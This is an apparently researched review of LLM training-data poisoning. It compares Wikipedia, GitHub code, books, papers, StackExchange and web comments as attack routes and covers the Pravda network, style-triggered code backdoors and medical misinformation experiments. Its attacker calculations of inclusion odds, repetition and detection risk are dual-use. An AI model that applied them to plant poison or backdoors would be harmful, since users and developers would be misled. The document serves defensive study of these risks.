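The editor Britta Gustafson, who discusses the ban in Techdirt, says many of the most popular articles are comprehensive but second-tier articles don't get such consistent attention. This matters more for training than for readers, because a bad edit to an obscure article may mislead only a few people, but a model builder who repeats the whole Wikipedia pool repeats that article as often as a famous one.

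### Who has tried to influence Wikipedia?

The Pravda network is a group of several hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, often by machine translation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and 133 were in the English edition. Editors added them faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

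The links prove that editors used the network as a source, but not that its operators added them. Most led to a site presented as Crimean news, which some editors may have mistaken for an ordinary local outlet. The Ukrainian articles with such links included detailed accounts of Russian military losses, which the Kremlin probably would not have wanted to promote.

A link to one of these sources also does not show that an article contains a false claim. Dataset builders often remove references when they convert Wikipedia to plain text for training, so the links may never reach the model. The possible harm comes from sentences that editors based on these sources, and DFRLab did not check how many of those were false.

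Companies and campaigners try to influence articles too. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) says that public relations firms commonly edit Wikipedia for clients. The paper studies the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. The group's records list 125 edits to 115 articles.

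These edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, so they are not poison in the usual sense. But they show that a few people with a shared aim can get over a hundred edits through ordinary review. Someone with a less honest aim could choose facts just as selectively.

Other groups have avoided Wikipedia's volunteers by building their own versions of the site. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation. One proposal was for an Armenian clone of Wikipedia with pro-Russian narratives in its most popular pages. Another document, about Germany, mentions 200,000 web pages and a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month.

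Ruwiki, a Russian encyclopedia that began as a copy of Wikipedia, is more open about its origins. Its editors have changed pages on subjects that matter to the Kremlin, and its article on the 2022 Bucha massacre calls the killings a provocation.

None of this involved editing Wikipedia. Text from a clone would normally reach a model through a web crawl, so it would have to pass the builder's filters, and it would not be repeated even if the builder repeated its Wikipedia data. It could still score well, because some quality classifiers give higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia.

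### Have any of these edits changed a model?

Brazilek and colleagues say that the animal welfare edits have already influenced the leading commercial models. Their experiments support a much narrower claim.

In the first, they took 36 sections on animal welfare and 36 on other subjects from the same Wikipedia articles, then used software to estimate which were most closely connected to how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model handled particular questions. For questions about animal welfare, the welfare sections filled 68% of the top five places. For other questions about the same companies and people, they filled 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

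We would expect roughly that from any text about animal welfare, whoever wrote it. The team did not compare the edits with welfare text by other people, or check whether Llama's original training data included the edits.

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned a smaller model with 1 billion parameters on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They estimated how much each passage had affected the model's predictions and repeated the process five times with the passages in a different order. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages came from the group every time.

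They also trained one model on only the group's passages and another on only the random ones. The first had a perplexity of 8.4 on the welfare text, against 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. According to the paper's summary, the welfare text was held out of training, but the description of the method suggests that the first model trained on those passages. If so, the improvement could be mostly memorisation.

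These results show that a small model learns from the edits when they make up half or all of a very small fine-tuning set. In pretraining, they would be a tiny fraction of the data. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model, partly because builders repeat Wikipedia. But Olmo 3's builders used only two thirds of their Wikipedia pool, and the calculation assumes the small model was trained on the edits among a trillion tokens of pretraining text, when it was actually trained on them among 236 passages. The study measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. All three authors disclose affiliations with animal welfare organisations.

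There is better evidence that propaganda from ordinary web pages has entered pretraining data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

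However, appearing in a crawl did not guarantee that the model could reproduce a text. It could not reproduce text from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the campaign's pages. The researchers could not test the Pravda network, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data. A model that can recite an article may still not repeat its claims when asked about the subject.

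Tests of chatbots are even harder to interpret, because many chatbots search the web before answering. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 relevant answers. The report attributes this to live search, so the result is not evidence about training.

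Results on the Pravda network are also mixed. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, mentions research in which models repeated the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, but its own study found that popular chatbots rarely cite the network's links. Both findings could be true, since a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing its source.

Manipulation of Wikipedia is well documented, but nobody has traced a change in a released model's behaviour to a Wikipedia edit. To do that, researchers would need to know which snapshot the model's builder used and, ideally, compare the model with one trained on the same data without the edit.

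### Small-language editions

Wikipedia has editions in about 300 languages, and many of them depend on very few editors. DFRLab found 28 links to the Pravda network in the edition in Bashkir and 25 in the one in Tatar, both minority languages of Russia. The far larger French edition also had 28. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the links are more concentrated in the smaller editions.

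A single contributor can shape a whole edition. In 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written over 20,000 articles in the Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with altered spellings. The teenager meant well and had been doing it for years. In the Cebuano edition, a program run by one Swedish contributor wrote most of the articles. Neither contributor was trying to influence AI, but if flawed articles can last for years because few people check an edition, deliberate falsehoods could too.

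Poisoning is a worse problem when a Wikipedia edition's own administrators are responsible for it. Brazilek and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kharazian, Starbird and Hill on the Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group took control of the edition's governance. Administrators of a captured edition can protect slanted articles and revert corrections, so giving volunteers more time to catch bad edits before a snapshot would not help.

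Small editions also tend to carry more weight in training. Carlini and colleagues point out that multilingual datasets often rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, because less other text is available. Builders may also repeat small languages many times. In the earlier example of a language that gets 11 passes, 23 poisoned articles would produce about 250 exposures. An attacker trying to influence what a model tells speakers of that language could therefore need fewer edits, with fewer people watching for them.

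Builders can also make the opposite choice and leave out a small edition if they doubt its quality.

### Would an edit work like the poison in experiments?

A typical Wikipedia edit would add much less poison than a document in the best-known experiment. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens each, and a large part of each was gibberish. An edit is more often a sentence or a paragraph in an article that other people wrote. If each edit added 50 tokens of poison, 250 edits would add 12,500, about 3% of the tokens in the experiment's 250 documents.

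We don't know how much this matters. The documents in the experiment also began with ordinary text, so clean text around the poison does not necessarily stop a model from learning the poison. But nobody seems to have tested whether a short poisoned fragment in a long article has as much effect as a whole poisoned document. The calculations above assume that it does, so they probably overestimate the attacker's influence.

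Gibberish after a strange trigger is about the easiest type of poison for a volunteer to notice. It is most likely to reach training data if it is live when Wikimedia makes a snapshot, and the attacker needs dozens or hundreds of such edits to succeed. These edits would share a trigger, so a volunteer who noticed one could search for the rest.

A biased claim with a source attached is much more likely to last. It can then appear in every later snapshot, on sites that copy Wikipedia, and in machine-written paraphrases of the article. Such a claim also needs only a sentence or two, as in the short question-and-answer pairs that Graf and colleagues used.

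Wikipedia's rules give limited protection against this kind of edit. In the study by Brazilek and colleagues, the passages that most consistently ranked as influential contained concrete details, such as a company's dated promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Brief statements of a politician's views ranked as influential less consistently. Wikipedia's editors ask for the same kind of concrete detail, supported by sources. Requiring sources makes it harder to invent facts but does little to stop someone from choosing true ones selectively.

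Post-training may remove most of a biased claim's effect, as it did when Graf and colleagues used a far larger share of poisoned data than a few Wikipedia edits could supply. The backdoors that researchers have tested may survive post-training better, but they would be hard to hide in an encyclopedia article.

The training data also contains many accurate texts about well-known subjects, which can counteract a false claim. A plausible false edit is probably most dangerous on an obscure subject, where few editors would notice it and the model has little else to learn from.

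## How open are code, books, papers and question-and-answer sites?

Anyone can publish code or answer a question online, and dataset builders collect both in bulk. Scientific papers usually have to pass moderators or reviewers, and an outsider can't add to a collection of century-old books. Question-and-answer sites and programmers' discussions on GitHub are easy to add to, and at least one documented mixture repeats them heavily. That mixture repeats code less, though code is just as open.

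### How code gets into a training set

Most public code is on GitHub, where programmers keep each project in a repository. According to *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), there is almost no barrier to publishing or altering a repository. Changing a popular project is harder, because its maintainers have to accept the change. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues read the contribution rules of leading Python repositories for *Poison with Style* (2026) and found that 68% enforce a formatting style on proposed changes. Such rules don't keep out malicious code that follows the required style.

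*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how one widely used code dataset was built. The team started from a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, and took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch. They kept files with a permissive licence or no licence, and dropped machine-generated files and those with very long lines. After removing near-duplicates, they scanned for malware and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. Such a scan detects known malicious programs, so it would probably miss a file that only demonstrates an insecure practice.

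Some builders filter much harder. Stack-Edu, the source of Olmo 3's code, contains files from The Stack v2 that classifiers rated as educational and well documented. Kandpal and colleagues used the same method for Comma with a lower threshold. Their filters cut 218 million openly licensed files to 70 million and removed about 95% of the data by size. Such filters would probably remove a carelessly written malicious file, but they might keep a neat one with helpful comments.

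### Stars as a sign of quality

GitHub users can give a repository a star to show that they like it or want to find it again. Some early datasets, including The Pile, used stars to pick out good code. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SantaCoder* with models of 1.1 billion parameters. Keeping only repositories with at least five stars removed 65% to 75% of the code, depending on the language, and made the model significantly worse at writing programs.

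Stars still have smaller roles in selecting code. When the builders of The Stack v2 found several near-identical files, they preferred the one from the repository with more stars and forks (copies made by other users). *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of how to trace poisoned code, uses a corpus of 1.08 million Python files from repositories with at least 100 stars.

A star count is poor evidence that code is trustworthy, because people can buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of five and a half years of GitHub records for accounts that starred one repository and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories within short periods. The search found about six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that appeared to have run a campaign to get them. At the peak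 in July 2024, repositories with such campaigns made up about 17% of all those that gained 50 or more stars that month. One repository had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and contained hidden code for stealing cryptocurrency.

About 84% of these repositories were active for less than ten days, and 90% had disappeared by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. He and colleagues think most of the deleted ones were malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, so their targets were people who download programs. The deleted repositories could still end up in training data, because Software Heritage archives code, and any copy it made before GitHub removed a repository could outlast the original.

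### How long bad code lasts

Bad code can last for years, because programmers copy files between projects and a fix to the original doesn't reach the copies. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, compared the 583 million distinct files in The Stack v2 with the version histories of nearly all public projects. They found that 17% of the files had a newer version, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. Roughly 17 million files therefore contained a bug that somebody had already fixed elsewhere. The cleaned and deduplicated version of the dataset still contained code affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued security flaws.

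These counts are approximate, since the method recognises a fix by keywords in the programmer's note about the change. The study also found that 58% of the files had never changed since they were created, which suggests that hardly anyone uses them. This may matter more for poisoning than the counts do, because an unused repository, unlike Wikipedia, has no volunteers checking for bad changes, so a deliberate flaw could stay there indefinitely.

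### Experiments with poisoned code

Researchers have been poisoning code models for at least five years. Tran and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Schuster and others that made two early models, GPT-2 and Pythia, recommend insecure encryption. A 2024 study by Aghakhani and others hid insecure examples in the explanatory text inside program files. Both studies used models far weaker than current ones.

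Tran and colleagues used the formatting style of a programmer's existing code as the trigger, so the backdoor needs no unusual phrase in the prompt. For each of five common security weaknesses, they built a training set of about 13,600 to 32,700 samples that paired poisoned examples with harmless ones. They fine-tuned three open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on these sets. In the most successful case, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote code with the chosen weakness for 95% of prompts in the trigger style. Its scores on ordinary programming tests fell by less than 6%.

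This attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download, and so has far more power than the outsider considered here. The experiment is good evidence that a modern code model can learn such a backdoor, but it did not test whether an outsider could plant one through GitHub. Tran and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on real insecure code from public projects was ineffective, because the code was low-quality and too varied. The millions of ordinary bugs in The Stack may therefore do less harm than a much smaller set of examples written to poison a model.

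*Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes an audit in which commercial models sometimes responded to ordinary programming requests with code containing the addresses of scam websites. In one real case, a user lost $2,500 after ChatGPT produced code that sent the private key of his cryptocurrency wallet to such a site. The addresses may not have come from code repositories, since scammers also advertise on web pages and forums. The scammers were probably trying to fool people, and the models learned the addresses as a side effect.

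### Books

Collections of old books are the safest source considered here. Comma's training data includes Project Gutenberg, books published before 1929 and a Library of Congress collection, all of them works whose authors can no longer change them. The books contain many outdated claims, but only someone who controls the digital copies could plant a new claim.

Open textbooks and self-published books are different, because people are still adding to them. The barriers vary:

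- **The Directory of Open Access Books** lists peer-reviewed books from publishers it trusts, so an outsider would have to get a manuscript past an editor and reviewers.
- **OERCommons** is a platform where educators share textbooks, lesson plans and worksheets.
- **BookCorpus2**, a part of The Pile, consists of self-published books that moderators had checked for quality and copyright.
- **A public list of free programming books** supplied 3,541 books for The Stack v2. The builders downloaded every available PDF it linked to, and whoever controls a linked file can replace it without touching the list.

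Kandpal and colleagues repeated the newer books far more than the old ones when training Comma. In the main part of training, they gave Project Gutenberg and the pre-1929 books one pass, the Library of Congress books a quarter of a pass, and the Directory of Open Access Books and OERCommons six passes each. The OERCommons filters checked language, length and toxic content, and removed personal details, but did not test whether the material was accurate.

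OERCommons, however, had only 5,249 documents after filtering and supplied 0.008% of the training tokens. Training passes over it six times, so an attacker would need at least 42 poisoned documents, nearly 1% of the collection, to match the 250-document experiment. Anyone who looked through the collection would have a fair chance of noticing them.

### Papers

How hard it is to add a paper depends on the collection. arXiv is a preprint server, so it publishes papers without waiting for peer review. Its moderators screen submissions for offensive language, plagiarism and unscientific content, but a false result in a competently written paper could get through. PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, mostly contains articles from biomedical journals, which normally send papers to reviewers before publishing them.

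In the main part of training, Comma's builders made six passes over arXiv papers and one over PubMed Central, although arXiv papers are less strictly checked. Kandpal and colleagues also included the abstract of every arXiv paper as a separate source, again with six passes. If a paper's licence allowed them to use the full text as well, the model probably trained on its abstract about 12 times. Deduplication would not have prevented this, because it compared whole documents, and an abstract is only a small part of a paper.

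The largest source in the main part of Comma's training was peS2o, a collection of 6.1 million open-access papers that supplied 27% of the tokens over six passes. Its filters remove papers that are too short, have incorrect details or contain scanning errors. About 40% of the papers are in medicine, so a medical article could get one pass if it came from PubMed Central, six if it came from peS2o, or seven if it came from both. The builders removed near-duplicates across all sources, but the two collections extract text differently, so some copies may have differed enough to be missed.

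PDFs from the wider web can be even easier to add to, since anyone with a website can post a document that looks like a paper. Olmo 3 drew on a pool of science PDFs about 45 times as large as its arXiv pool, but trained on less than one full pass of it. Ettinger and colleagues then reused the longer PDFs in a final stage that taught the model to handle long documents. That stage used at most 100 billion tokens, while the PDFs of more than 8,000 tokens contain 640 billion, so most of them would not have appeared again.

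As with a deleted Wikipedia edit, a paper that a journal has retracted can remain in existing datasets.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Eric Oermann and colleagues examined which parts of The Pile an outsider could fill with medical misinformation if somebody collected the dataset again today. They classed sources with peer review, expert checks or similar controls as stable, including PubMed, arXiv, patents and old books. The vulnerable sources included web crawls, GitHub, StackExchange and video subtitles.

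They then counted how often medical terms appeared in each source. Most mentions were in PubMed articles and abstracts, but many were in Common Crawl. So even in medicine, which has a huge peer-reviewed literature, a model learns partly from web pages that anyone can write.

Some of the labels are debatable. The team classed Wikipedia as stable because of its reputation for careful moderation, but acknowledged that a well-timed edit could get into a snapshot. The arXiv label depends on treating moderation as expert verification, though moderators do not check a paper's results as reviewers would.

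To test the effect of misinformation, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which the false articles made up 0.5% or 1%. They then reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, reports that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical content. Standard medical tests failed to detect the poisoned models.

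At 600 tokens per article, 0.001% of the training data is about 520 articles for the smaller models and 1,750 for the larger ones. If the models trained on a source six times and each repeat had as much effect as a new article, an attacker would need about 90 articles for the smaller models and 290 for the larger ones.

The higher poisoning rates probably already meant repeating articles. All 50,000 articles contain about 30 million tokens, while 1% of the smaller models' training text is 314 million. Each article would therefore have appeared about ten times, or five times at the 0.5% rate, which is similar to how often real mixtures repeat favoured sources. But the team did not compare this repetition with the same amount of new text. They also fed the articles straight into training, so the experiment did not test whether a website, a crawler or a filter would have stopped them.

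### Question-and-answer sites and GitHub discussions

StackExchange is a group of question-and-answer sites. The best known is Stack Overflow, which covers programming. Researchers disagree about how well StackExchange is controlled. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) treats Stack Overflow answers as vetted, because users vote on them and the person who asked can accept one. Oermann and colleagues class StackExchange as vulnerable because anyone can comment. Both descriptions are accurate, but users can vote on an answer only after it is online.

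It matters whether the builder of a training dataset uses the votes. Kandpal and colleagues turned each question into one document with all its answers and comments, putting the accepted answer first and the others in order of votes. An unpopular answer therefore appeared lower in the document but stayed in the dataset. They removed personal details and filtered only for English, which kept 93% of the documents. In the main part of training, the model made six passes over these documents, which supplied 13% of the tokens in that part.

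The Stack v2 was more selective with StackExchange. It dropped questions with fewer than three answers and used a small classifier, trained to detect answers that did not match their questions, to remove irrelevant text. But a harmful answer that addressed its question would still pass the classifier. The malware scan covered code, notebooks and GitHub discussions, but not the StackExchange text, even though the answers often contain code.

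Harmful posts can also stay in training data after the site removes them. StackExchange stopped publishing its data on the Internet Archive in July 2024, and its replacement export tool leaves out many questions. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used copies that volunteers had uploaded in December 2024 and filled the gaps from the last official release. If a moderator had deleted a harmful question between July and December, filling the gaps could have restored it. Relying on volunteers' copies also means trusting that nobody altered them.

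GitHub also has discussions, where users report bugs and comment on proposed changes. Kandpal and colleagues collected these from a public log of GitHub events and gave them six passes too, three times as many as the code. The log does not record edits, so the training data contains each comment as first posted, even if someone later corrects it or removes a malicious link.

The Stack v2 has stricter rules for the same material. Its builders kept a bug report if at least two people had taken part or if it was a fairly short post by one person. They kept proposed changes only if a maintainer had approved or merged them. The need for approval is a real barrier to an attacker, but one person with two accounts could meet the two-person rule for bug reports.

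### Openness and repetition together

The table sorts the sources first by openness and then by how often they were repeated in the main part of Comma's training. The openness ratings are judgements based on who can add text and who checks it before it appears.

| Source | Openness | Check before publication | Passes in Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | High | Little; users vote afterwards | 6 |
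| GitHub discussions | High | Little | 6 |
| Code | High | None for a user's own repository | 2 |
| Shared teaching materials (OERCommons) | Medium | Varies | 6 |
| arXiv papers | Medium | Moderators | 6 |
| Open-access papers (peS2o) | Medium to low | Varies by journal or server | 6 |
| Peer-reviewed open-access books | Low | Editors and reviewers | 6 |
| PubMed Central | Low | Usually journal reviewers | 1 |
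| Project Gutenberg and pre-1929 books | Almost none | Closed to new text | 1 |
| Library of Congress books | Almost none | Closed to new text | 0.25 |

StackExchange and GitHub discussions rank highest for openness and repetition combined. An outsider can post on either without approval, and each post that passed the filters was used six times. arXiv ranks next, with the same repetition but modest screening of submissions. Code would rank alongside the top two in a mixture that repeated it more, as the Olmo 3 and Soofi S mixtures did.

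How sources rank by risk depends heavily on who builds the training mix. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage had no separate pool for StackExchange or GitHub discussions, the two riskiest sources in Comma, so they could have reached that model only through its web crawl or another pool.

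## Which sources would an attacker gain most from?

An attacker who needs only a few dozen poisoned documents would gain most from a small source that outsiders can add to and model developers repeat heavily, such as StackExchange in Comma's mixture. An attacker who needs many thousands would gain more from ordinary web pages, because curated sources are too small and too closely watched to take that many. Wikipedia is clearly a better target than the web on LLaMA's figures, but barely better on Olmo 3's. All these comparisons are rough and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

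### Expected exposures per attempt

Suppose an attacker tries to place one poisoned text in a source. If *p* is the inclusion probability and *r* is the repetition factor, the expected number of exposures is

*E* = *p* × *r*

A source that the model trains on six times gives an average of 0.06 exposures per attempt if one attempt in 100 succeeds. A source that it trains on only once gives 0.1 if one attempt in ten succeeds, so it is the better target.

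The two numbers have to be defined consistently. If *p* already accounts for pages that the builder's quality filter removes, then *r* should be the average for the pages that remain. Otherwise the calculation counts the same loss twice.

### How often would a web comment reach the training data?

The 0.13% estimate for web comments comes from a method that Graf and colleagues call HalfLife. It multiplies the chances of getting through three stages:

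1. **The page has comments.** The team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.
2. **The comment survives text extraction.** They replaced real comments in stored pages with short poisoned questions and answers, then converted the pages to plain text with a program that Olmo 3's builders also used. The poison survived in 71.9% of cases.
3. **The page survives filtering.** Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages. An English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters kept 5.5%.

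The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about one page in 750.

Whether a page passed the filters seems to have depended much more on the page itself than on the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the poisoned versions. The team also had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from earlier attempts, but their survival rate did not improve significantly. An attacker may therefore have little control over whether a comment passes, but the filters also do little to single out malicious comments.

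Some ways of putting text on other people's pages fail completely. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them. DFRLab found the same obstacle with websites from Glassbridge, a pro-China influence operation. Common Crawl had saved the pages DFRLab checked without any article text.

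### What the 0.13% leaves out

Graf and colleagues worked with stored pages and tested posting only on their own private copies of blogging software, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites or their users. Their estimate therefore does not account for spam filters that block a comment or moderators who delete it before the crawler returns.

It also counts every page with a comment system, including those that require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could not post on the others, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%.

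The estimate could also be too low for some builders. It uses the filters from the dataset behind Olmo 3, and a builder with looser filters would keep more pages. The English filter also rejects every page in another language, so an English page would have better than average odds of passing.

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. But this assumes each comment has as much effect as one of the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, which were over 30 times as long. Unless a short comment teaches a model as much as a long document, the attacker would need many more comments.

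### Comparing comments with Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of malicious Wikipedia edits could get into a snapshot, which is 50 times the figure for a random web page. Most attempts on random pages fail immediately because there is nowhere to comment, and these failures take the attacker almost no effort. On a page already known to take comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and Wikipedia's figure is only about 1.6 times that.

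Even this ratio is misleading, because the Wikipedia percentage leaves out the effect of the builder's filters and the comment percentage leaves out the effect of moderators. Including every stage would lower both percentages, but nobody knows which would fall further, so at best they can be compared by order of magnitude.

The 6.5% figure for Wikipedia is also the chance of an edit getting into one particular snapshot. If a builder picked at random from a year of twice-monthly snapshots, an edit that was live for only one of them would have a 1 in 24 chance of being in the one picked. Its inclusion probability would fall to about 0.27%, far below the 4% for a page that takes comments. An edit that nobody undoes avoids this problem.

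Builders may also use an old snapshot of a favoured source. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, but its web crawl runs to the end of 2024. Poison added in the 21 months between those dates could reach the model's main training stage through a web page but not through its Wikipedia pool. The builders used 104 crawl snapshots, so a comment that stayed online had many chances to be collected.

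### Adding repetition

The table shows the expected exposures from 1,000 attempts. It uses the 6.5% estimate without the penalty for choosing the wrong snapshot.

| Target | LLaMA | Olmo 3, average page | Olmo 3, if every surviving page were top-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 159 | 44 | 44 |
| Web page known to take comments | 43 | 36 | 276 |
| Random web page | 1.5 | 1.2 | 9 |

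Touvron and colleagues report that LLaMA's training made 2.45 passes over Wikipedia and 1.10 over its main web crawl, so repetition favours Wikipedia by a factor of 2.2. This raises an attacker's gain from Wikipedia from 1.6 to 3.7 times the gain from a page known to take comments, and from about 50 to 110 times the gain from a random page.

In Olmo 3, repetition favours the web over Wikipedia. The whole crawl averaged 0.55 passes, but that average includes discarded pages, which the filtering stage in the comment estimate already accounts for. If the builders dropped the bottom 40%, the remaining pages averaged about 0.92 passes, compared with 0.68 for Wikipedia. An attacker would then gain only about 1.2 times as much from Wikipedia as from a page that takes comments, a difference far too small to trust.

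The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that every page that survives the filters gets seven passes, the most the builders allowed for any page. Most pages would get far fewer, and pages with reader comments may not score especially well. But if a sixth of the surviving pages reached the top band, those pages alone would produce about as many exposures as the same number of attempts on Wikipedia.

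Another weakness of the LLaMA column is that it applies Olmo 3's filters, although LLaMA's builders used different ones, including a classifier that dropped pages unlike those Wikipedia cites as references. A page with a long comment section may have been less likely to pass LLaMA's filters than Olmo 3's.

StackExchange could be a much better target than Wikipedia in a training mixture like Comma's. Comma's builders kept 93% of the StackExchange documents and trained the model on them for 6.3 passes. A malicious post that was still up when the site was copied would therefore produce about 5.9 exposures on average, compared with about 0.42 for an attempted Wikipedia edit. Moderators would have to remove more than nine in ten malicious posts before the copy to reduce the exposures per attempted post to Wikipedia's level, and nobody seems to have measured how many they remove.

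That advantage depends on the mixture. LLaMA's training made only 1.03 passes over StackExchange, and Olmo 3 had no separate StackExchange pool in its main training stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three mixtures for a late stage of training OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The builders repeated StackExchange text twice in the medium-sized mixture and four times in the largest.

### Cost and the risk of detection

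Writing poison is cheap, at about a fifth of a cent per false article in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. An attacker's main difficulty is getting the text accepted and keeping it there, so a source with a high *E* can still be a poor target if each attempt takes a lot of work.

Control of a website can also be cheap. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets by spending $60 on expired web addresses. This attack worked because the datasets were lists of links, so each user had to download the images again. It would not change text that Common Crawl had already saved. The researchers checked two image datasets for signs of this attack and found none.

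Detection is a bigger problem on a site with a shared community of volunteers, since one discovery can expose a whole campaign. Suppose each poisoned article has a 1% chance of arousing suspicion before the snapshot, and one discovery leads volunteers to remove them all. The chance that a campaign of *n* articles survives is

(1 − 0.01)^*n*

A campaign of 250 articles would have an 8% chance of surviving, but one of 42 would have a 66% chance. Six passes over Wikipedia could therefore help an attacker more than sixfold, because a campaign that needs fewer articles is also more likely to escape notice.

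When comments are spread across unrelated websites, finding one doesn't necessarily expose the others. If each comment has the same 1% chance of being discovered, an attacker with 250 comments would expect to lose two or three. No moderator sees all the sites, although a careful dataset builder could still search the whole crawl for repeated text.

### How much poison can a source hold?

Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of Olmo 3's main training tokens. Even an attacker who replaced every word in that pool couldn't make poisoned text 0.1% of the training data, the share used in many poisoning experiments. In Comma, where Wikipedia and its sister sites supplied about 9% of the tokens, altering roughly 1% of their text would be enough to reach that share. Heavy repetition therefore lets a small source influence more of a model's training.

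An attacker has more room to place poisoned content on the web than on Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents available for Olmo 3, half of the 0.13% of web pages that a comment could reach. The comparison is rough because the web figure is a share of raw pages, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of documents that had already passed the filters. But Common Crawl supplied 97% of those documents, so there is little doubt that the pages open to comments are the larger group.

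One operation can put tens of thousands of articles on the web. DFRLab found 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It had counted only 133 links to the network in English Wikipedia.

If 1% of those 40,000 pages passed a builder's filters, 400 would enter the training data. That is more than the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiment, though these articles are propaganda and contain no trigger. Archived pages may also leave no detectable trace in a model, as with the other Russian campaign DFRLab tested.

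### How many developers use the source?

A single placement can affect several models. If developer *d* has inclusion probability *p*_*d* and repetition factor *r*_*d*, the expected exposures across all developers are

*E*_total = Σ *p*_*d* × *r*_*d*

This favours sources that almost everyone uses. Zhang and colleagues say that Wikipedia is in nearly every pretraining mixture, and Common Crawl is also very widely used. A small collection of teaching materials may be repeated six times in one model's training data but left out of another's.

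A poisoned document's chances of reaching different developers are not independent if those developers use the same prepared dataset. A document that survives the dataset's filters can reach all of them, while one that fails reaches none. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release open models to be more exposed, because they rely more on public datasets and are less likely to filter them strictly.

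### Curated sources or the open web?

The main argument for attacking curated sources is that their inclusion is predictable. Carlini and colleagues emphasise that an attacker can know in advance that Wikipedia will be in a dataset, and roughly when each article will be copied. Someone who posts on a random website can't be sure of either. Zhang and colleagues add that dataset builders often give Wikipedia extra weight because they trust it. Builders may also apply fewer filters to a trusted source. For example, Ettinger and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages of 25 words or fewer, but did not describe applying a quality classifier to Wikipedia as they did to web pages.

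Graf and colleagues argue that earlier research paid too much attention to Wikipedia and too little to the web pages that supply most of the training data. Carlini and colleagues also recognise that the web is harder to defend, because Common Crawl has no trusted curator who could detect a malicious change. The medical study similarly classed Wikipedia as stable and web crawls as vulnerable.

Much of this disagreement is about how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Each attempt can have a better chance of success in a curated source, but the web allows far more attempts. An attacker who needs only 42 documents therefore cares mostly about the chance of success per attempt, while one who needs 50,000 cares mostly about how many attempts are possible.

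Repetition used to be a strong reason to think an attacker would gain most from curated sources, but it has become a weaker one. It held for GPT-3 and LLaMA, and it still holds for Comma, but Olmo 3's builders gave their best web pages up to ten times as many passes as the average Wikipedia article. A source's reputation is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and a small source needs little extra protection if the builder doesn't repeat it and keeps it closed to outsiders.

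### Backdoors

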